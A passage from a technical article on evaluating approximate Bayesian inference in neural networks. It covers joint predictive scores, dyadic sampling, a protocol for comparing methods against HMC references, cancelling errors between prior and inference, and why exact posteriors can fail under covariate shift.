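A distance such as the maximum mean discrepancy then compares these vectors with those from an HMC reference run. In the first regression problem of Staber and Da Veiga, the weight-space distance from HMC was 5.8 for the Laplace approximation and about 5 or more for every other method except deep ensembles. The differences between methods were much clearer in function space, where the best methods came close to zero and the Laplace approximation was at 1.3.

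The result depends on the chosen inputs. If they all lie near the training data, the comparison misses any uncertainty the approximation has lost in the gaps between data points. Comparing whole vectors of outputs is also important, because two approximations can agree at each input separately and still disagree about how the outputs vary together.

### Scoring several predictions together

An example with two inputs, A and B, shows what single-point scores miss. Suppose that under the exact posterior, half the networks give class 1 a probability of 0.9 at both inputs and the other half give it 0.1 at both. One approximation consists of a single network that gives 0.5 at both. In another, half the networks give 0.9 at A and 0.1 at B, and the other half do the reverse. All three forecast a probability of 0.5 at each input, so every single-point log score is −0.69, whatever happens. Their joint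 forecasts differ:

| Forecast | Both class 1 | Only A | Only B | Neither | Expected joint log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 | −1.16 |
| Single network | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Opposed networks | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.09 | −2.14 |

The last column assumes that outcomes follow the exact forecast. Observing class 1 at A raises the probability of class 1 at B to 0.82 under the exact posterior, leaves it at 0.50 under the single network, and lowers it to 0.18 under the opposed networks.

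The same idea works with two observations at one input. If $Y_1 = f(x; w) + \varepsilon_1$ and $Y_2 = f(x; w) + \varepsilon_2$ with independent noise, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2 \mid x) = \mathrm{Var}_w\big[f(x; w)\big].$$

The covariance between two outcomes contains only the uncertainty about the weights, whereas a single-point score combines that uncertainty with the noise. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) uses this relation to estimate a model's own uncertainty by training the model to predict pairs of outcomes.

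A joint score on real data still measures closeness to the data-generating process. It becomes a test of fidelity when the data come from the prior, and Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, combined the two ideas. They drew classification problems with two-dimensional inputs from random networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. They then measured the KL divergence from the true class probabilities to each method's forecast, for one test point and for ten together. Lower is better:

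| Method | Accuracy | One point | Ten points together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.793 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.792 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.793 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.792 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.793 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.790 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin sampler | 0.796 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

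A hypermodel generates a network's weights from a random input. Prior functions are fixed random networks, one added to each member of an ensemble so that the members still differ where there is little data. Prior functions barely affect the single-point score but reduce the joint divergence by a quarter. The sampler performed best but needed orders of magnitude more computation. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) also uses prior functions to obtain joint forecasts when choosing batches of molecules.

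With many input dimensions, ten random test points rarely have related outcomes. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bag of 1,000 coins with unknown biases. If someone draws a coin at random, tosses it and puts it back, ten times over, the chance of tossing any coin twice is about 4%, so the joint score hardly differs from ten separate scores. In logistic regression with five or more inputs, even 10,000 random test points did not clearly separate the exact forecast from an uninformed one.

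Osband and colleagues' remedy is dyadic sampling, which picks two inputs at random and draws the ten test points from those two, with repeats. With only one input, a method that wrongly treated all outcomes as related would pass the test. They acknowledge that a method could handle pairs of inputs well and still get larger groups wrong.

On ten real datasets, the tuned methods had similar single-point scores but very different dyadic scores, which had a correlation of 0.94 with those on simulated data. However, the dyadic score on real data can reward a method for treating label noise as uncertainty about the weights. Each test input has only one label, so repeating the input also repeats the label, as if labels had no noise. If both labels are equally likely, a network that correctly predicts 0.5 gets a log score of −3.47 on five copies of the label, while an equal mixture of two networks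 that are certain of opposite labels gets −0.69.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Fix the prior, the likelihood and the training set before running any method, including the reference. This covers the noise level, the likelihood exponent and any data augmentation. Rochussen and Fortuin found that the ELBO favours too large a noise level, because the approximations are worse at low noise, so methods that each choose their own noise end up approximating different posteriors.

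2. Check every implementation on a model with a closed-form posterior. Then use many datasets simulated from the network's prior, along with the real data. The simulated datasets also show how much the results vary between training sets.

3. Tune each method on its own objective, which is the ELBO for variational inference and the acceptance rate and autocorrelation for HMC. In a later experiment, Rochussen and Fortuin tuned HMC from plots of the log posterior and the autocorrelation of the samples, without using test predictions. For methods with no suitable objective, such as SWAG and dropout, allow an equal number of settings and choose between them on separate simulated datasets. Tuning on real validation data would bring back the selection bias.

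4. Apply the same stopping policy throughout. The best choice is to run every method until its own objective or diagnostics settle. If that takes too long, give all methods the same amount of computation and report which ones were still changing. Do not restore the weights with the best validation loss for some methods only.

5. Choose the test inputs in advance, and include gaps in the training data and regions beyond its range. Report the results for these regions separately. Include pairs of nearby inputs for joint scores.

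6. Report fidelity and prediction in separate tables. The first should contain function-space distances from the reference, with the distance between independent reference chains for scale, and the joint scores on simulated data. The second should contain test log-likelihood, CRPS and coverage on real data. Do not merge the two into one ranking, since a method can come first in one table and last in the other.

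## If the predictions are good, does the exact posterior matter?

Test-set predictions are enough to judge a method that will only be used on similar inputs, but anyone who wants to interpret parameters, predict under new conditions or find out what is wrong with a model needs to know more. Even then, a closer approximation to the exact posterior doesn't guarantee better predictions under new conditions. Image classifiers sampled with HMC have predicted worse than a single trained network when the inputs changed.

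### The case for judging by predictions

The exact posterior is only as good as the prior and likelihood behind it. Researchers usually give neural network weights independent Gaussian priors for convenience, not because anyone has beliefs about individual weights. The likelihood is usually wrong too. The classical argument that the exact posterior forecasts best assumes that both are right. Without that assumption, a forecast deserves no extra trust for coming from Bayes' rule, whereas a held-out test measures how well a method forecasts, which is what the user cares about. On this view, a method that forecasts better is better even if it approximates the exact posterior poorly.

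Deshpande and colleagues concede much of this. They write that many analyses aim to predict accurately or to find out whether a treatment will help people, and that a Bayesian approach is just one means to that end. They also accept that many arguments for basing decisions on the exact posterior assume a correct model, which nobody can count on in practice. They think test log-likelihood may be a compelling measure for prediction, but they object to treating a high score as evidence that an approximation is close to the posterior, or that it will also do well on other predictive measures such as RMSE.

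Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, hold a milder version of the predictive position. They argue that an accurate predictive distribution doesn't require posterior samples or a faithful approximation to the posterior over weights. In their view, it is more important to average over good networks that make different forecasts, because many similar networks from one region add little. But they still aim to match the exact posterior's forecast, and they defend vague Gaussian priors as reasonable for neural networks.

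McLatchie and colleagues target a predictively oriented posterior instead of the exact one. They argue that the exact posterior's growing certainty can be unhelpful even in science. One example is the Hubble tension, a conflict between the measured expansion rate of the universe and the rate that the standard cosmological model predicts. More data of the same kind would not make cosmologists more confident in that model's best-fitting version, yet the exact posterior would keep narrowing around it. Their alternative has no simple rule for adding a new observation and no explicit density. A later paper, *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, derives an approximation whose density can be computed at any point.

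There is also a theoretical reason to worry more about the model than about inference. Let $d$ be total variation distance, $p_*$ the data-generating process, $p$ the exact forecast and $p_q$ the variational one. Then

$$d(p_*, p_q) \;\le\; \underbrace{d(p_*, p)}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{d(p, p_q)}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

Wang and Blei (2019) prove in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that, for regular models, the approximation error vanishes as data accumulate, but the model error remains if the model is wrong. Their proof requires a single best parameter value, and the symmetries of a neural network rule that out.

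### What good predictions leave open

Yao and colleagues disagree, arguing that predictive scores conflate bad models with bad inference. The difference matters most obviously when someone draws a conclusion about a parameter, as with the slope whose interval included zero only under the higher-scoring approximation. Even then, Wang and Blei point out that if the model is misspecified, the exact posterior's intervals can cover the truth far too rarely or far too often. Accurate inference ensures only that a conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, which may be false.

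A decision that depends on several outcomes at once also depends on how their prediction errors are correlated. Suppose an electricity supplier forecasts demand in ten towns, and uncertainty about the weights gives each forecast a standard deviation of 1 unit. The error in total demand has a standard deviation of 3.2 units if the ten errors are independent and 10 units if they are perfectly correlated. The supplier would need about three times as much reserve capacity in the second case, but test log-likelihood is the same in both unless it scores the towns jointly.

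A test score also doesn't measure how well a model predicts on inputs unlike those in the test set. Forecasts for such inputs depend heavily on the prior, so when they are poor, a modeller needs to know whether the prior or the inference method caused the error.

### Two errors that cancel

A poor prior and a poor inference method can together produce excellent forecasts. In a region without training data, the prior determines most of the spread in the network's output. Suppose the true curve there differs from the centre of the forecast by a mean square of 0.25 and the noise variance is 0.05, so the forecast's mean squared error is 0.30. The stated prior is too wide and gives the output a variance of 1.00 under the exact posterior. The inference method always returns a quarter of the exact variance, so here it returns 0.25, which matches the curve's mean square difference from the centre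 of the forecast.

| Prior | Inference | Output variance | Forecast variance | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too wide | Exact | 1.00 | 1.05 | −1.09 |
| Too wide | Too narrow | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.82 |
| Improved | Too narrow | 0.06 | 0.11 | −1.16 |
| Improved | Exact | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.82 |

A modeller who starts from the second row sees nothing wrong, because the forecast variance equals the mean squared error. Improving the prior alone lowers the score by 0.34, so the modeller would probably reject the better prior. Correcting the inference alone lowers it by 0.27. Making both changes only returns the score on this test set to its original value, but it improves forecasts at other inputs. Close to the training data, the prior has little influence, so it adds no excess width to offset the inference error, and the old method's forecasts are too narrow.

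Comparing the method's output with a reliable reference would show that it returns a quarter of the exact variance under either prior. The modeller could then fix the inference before choosing between the priors by how well they predict.

Recent experiments show that priors are hard to judge through approximate inference. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* compared up to four prior families under each of seven approximate methods and found that the family made little difference. Fortuin and colleagues had earlier found that heavy-tailed priors improved predictions with a stochastic-gradient sampler. Poor approximations may therefore hide the benefit of a better prior. But the family may matter little in some tasks, since Izmailov and colleagues used HMC with three different families on film reviews and got accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%.

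The 2026 paper advises practitioners to tune the posterior temperature on validation data before spending much effort on simple priors. That is reasonable advice for prediction, but the tuning adds another adjustment that can offset an error elsewhere.

### Cancellation when the model is correct

Errors can cancel even when the prior and likelihood are both right, as Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, show for linear regression. Take two inputs that are always equal in the training data. The data determine the sum of the two coefficients but contain no information about their difference. With standard Gaussian priors, the inverse covariance of the exact posterior might be

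$$\Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Variational inference with independent Gaussians uses only the diagonal and gives each coefficient a variance of 0.1. For test inputs of length 1, the output variances are:

| Test input | Exact posterior | Variational | Variational at $T = 0.53$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs equal, as in training | 0.053 | 0.10 | 0.053 |
| Inputs equal and opposite | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.053 |

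The approximation's variance is nearly twice the correct value where the data lie, but only a tenth of the correct value in the direction the data never cover. Odgers and colleagues prove that when every coefficient has the same Gaussian prior, the variational output variance, averaged over the training inputs, is at least as large as the exact output variance. Variational inference can therefore overestimate the variance of the predictions even though it underestimates the variance of the weights.

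Cooling the approximation to a temperature of 0.53 makes the first row exactly right and the second row worse. Tuning for prediction on validation data that resemble the training data would favour this temperature, bringing the forecasts closer to the exact posterior's, but only at familiar inputs. Odgers and colleagues found that on unfamiliar inputs, a warm posterior (with a temperature above 1) came closer to the exact forecasts and also predicted better.

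### Exact posteriors under changed inputs

Despite these results, experiments on images suggest that the exact posterior is not the safest guide to unfamiliar inputs. In the HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues, HMC led the four other methods on CIFAR-10 but was the worst of the five on corrupted versions of the images, across 16 kinds of corruption such as noise and blur.

HMC was much worse than a deep ensemble at classifying corrupted images, but slightly better at detecting images from a different dataset. When classifier confidence was used to tell CIFAR-10 images from house-number photographs, HMC correctly ranked a random pair, one from each dataset, 88% of the time, against 85% for the deep ensemble.

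A follow-up by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, proposes a mechanism. On the most heavily pixelated images, HMC's accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for a MAP network, although HMC was over 5 percentage points better on clean images. The explanation starts with handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are black, with value zero, in every training image. A weight $w_k$ attached to such a pixel never affects the likelihood. If the prior treats it as independent of the other weights $w_{-k}$, the posterior factorises:

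$$p(w_k, w_{-k} \mid \mathcal{D}) = p(w_k)\, p(w_{-k} \mid \mathcal{D}).$$

If a corner pixel is black in every training image, the first-layer weight attached to it keeps its prior distribution, however many images are in the training set. MAP training sets that weight to zero, its most probable value under the prior. If noise brightens the pixel in a test image, the change has no effect on the MAP network's output, while each posterior sample multiplies the change by a random weight.

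For example, suppose 100 such pixels take the value 0.5 and their weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.1. Together they add a random amount with standard deviation $0.1 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.5$ to a hidden unit's input. Averaging over many networks doesn't remove the effect, because a ReLU unit sets negative inputs to zero. If the unit's other inputs sum to zero, its output is 0 under the MAP weights but 0.2 on average under the posterior. In linear regression the positive and negative amounts would cancel, leaving the mean prediction unchanged.

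The same thing happens in any direction in which the training inputs don't vary, even if every pixel varies. Such directions are common in small datasets. A set of 500 images with 784 pixels each can vary in at most 499 directions, so the weights follow the prior in at least 285 others. In convolutional networks, the relevant directions are those of the small image patches that the first layer processes.

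Izmailov and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise to digits along selected directions. Noise along the 50 directions with the least variation in the training data hurt HMC but hardly affected MAP, while noise along the 50 with the most variation affected both similarly. The sampled weights also had almost exactly their prior spread in the low-variation directions. The researchers used single chains of only 100 iterations, but these two checks support the mechanism more directly than accuracy on corrupted images does.

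Deep ensembles avoid the problem because weight decay pulls each member's irrelevant weights towards zero. Variational inference can partly avoid it by underestimating the variance in directions absent from training, as in the two-input example, where the approximation had only a tenth of the exact variance. But if a pixel is always black, a fully converged variational posterior over that pixel's weights would still match the prior. These methods are more robust partly because they depart from the exact posterior where the prior is unsuitable, so here too the approximation error offsets the error in the prior.

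### Repairing the prior

If the prior is at fault, changing it should help while the inference stays the same. The follow-up tested a prior called EmpCov, which gives each hidden unit's first-layer weights the distribution

$$\mathcal{N}\big(0,\; \alpha C + \epsilon I\big),$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. In a direction where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so the weights stay near zero. HMC with this prior was much more robust and became competitive with deep ensembles.

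The repair was incomplete, because HMC still did worse than MAP on images with altered contrast, and a convolutional network for digits needed a further change to the prior. Switching to heavy-tailed priors did not solve the problem. Cold posteriors, which had looked promising in the earlier HMC study, did not solve it either. At a temperature of 0.01, they improved performance under some kinds of noise but reduced it under other corruptions, with little improvement on average.

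Cooling can help with noisy images while warming helps in Odgers and colleagues' regressions because the priors differ in quality. Odgers and colleagues assume that the real coefficients follow the prior, so a change in an unfamiliar direction can greatly affect the outcome. In a noisy photograph, the brightened corner pixels have nothing to do with the object. EmpCov treats unfamiliar directions as irrelevant, which suits the photograph but would make predictions overconfident in the regressions.

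Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, increase the uncertainty of predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Their example is a logistic regression in which one feature barely varies during training, so its coefficient could be large or small. They let the prior depend on the new input $x^*$ as well as the training inputs. For classification, $x^*$ adds the term $\sum_y \log p(y \mid x^*, w)$ to the log prior. This term is highest when the network gives every class the same probability, so the prior pulls the prediction at $x^*$ towards uncertainty unless the training data strongly support a confident one. They report better accuracy and calibration than existing methods when the input distribution changes. With such a prior, each new input has its own exact posterior, so the goal is no longer to match one fixed distribution.

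### What depends on the purpose

The image experiments show that accurate posterior sampling does not guarantee good forecasts when the inputs change. A method's robustness to such changes is therefore not evidence that it approximates the posterior well.

The operator of a photo classifier who expects blur and noise can add blurred and noisy images to the test set and choose the method that does best. Knowing how closely each method approximates the exact posterior adds little to that decision. But nobody can test for a change they haven't anticipated, so a modeller who wants to prepare for one has to examine the model's assumptions. The follow-up could trace HMC's failure to the prior on particular weights because the samples followed the posterior closely enough to show that prior's effect, whereas with a deep ensemble the same prior would have looked harmless.
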